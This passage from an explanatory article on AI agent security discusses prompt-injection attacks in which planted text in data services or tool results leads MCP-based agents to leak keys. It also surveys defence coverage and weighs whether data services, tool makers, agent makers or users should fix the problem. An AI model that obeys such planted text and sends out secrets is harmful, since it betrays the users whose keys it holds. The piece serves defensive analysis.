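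Rostamzadeh and colleagues judged whether each of the 13 defences was in a position to stop an attack, but didn't measure how often it would. They didn't include CaMeL or general-purpose sandboxes, so a carefully configured machine may be safer than these figures suggest.

Acharya and Gupta (2026) reached a similar result with a different list in *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents*. None of the 12 defences they examined covered more than 34% of the threats. One of those threats is the combination of tools that are harmless on their own, such as one that reads files and one that sends email. They propose a layered design that would cover a theoretical 91%. Layers help most when they fail for different reasons. Two detectors that look for suspicious wording might both miss a friendly product description, but the theft would still fail if there were no key to steal.

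### Who should fix it?

The companies involved disagree about who is responsible. Upstash changed its own service within days of Noma's report about Context7. Sentry declined to fix the root cause of agentjacking and pointed to model providers' protections.

- **The data service** can label strangers' text and remove formatting that makes it look official, but it can't control what an agent then does with it.
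- **The tool maker** can limit what a tool reveals. Radosevich and Halloran argue that safety shouldn't depend on the model alone and that developers should build protection into their servers. A debugging tool could, for example, list the names of environment variables and hide their values. But a server that receives a request for a file usually can't tell whether the user or a planted record prompted it.
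- **The agent maker** controls the host, which handles the retrieved text, the tool results and the outgoing calls. But strict rules would make the product less useful, and the agent maker can't know which colleagues should see which data.
- **The user** chooses the servers and supplies the keys. Errico and colleagues point out that people can now connect systems without an engineer's help. They may also trust a server because it appears in the official MCP registry, which checks only that the publisher controls a code repository or web domain.

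The agent maker arguably bears the most responsibility, because only the host can connect a stranger's text to a key that is about to be sent out. The maker could ship the agent with strict rules turned on and let users relax them for particular tasks. Users or their employers still have to decide what each key may do, since nobody else knows what the work requires. But an individual can't reasonably be expected to foresee how four tools that each work as intended could combine to leak a key.
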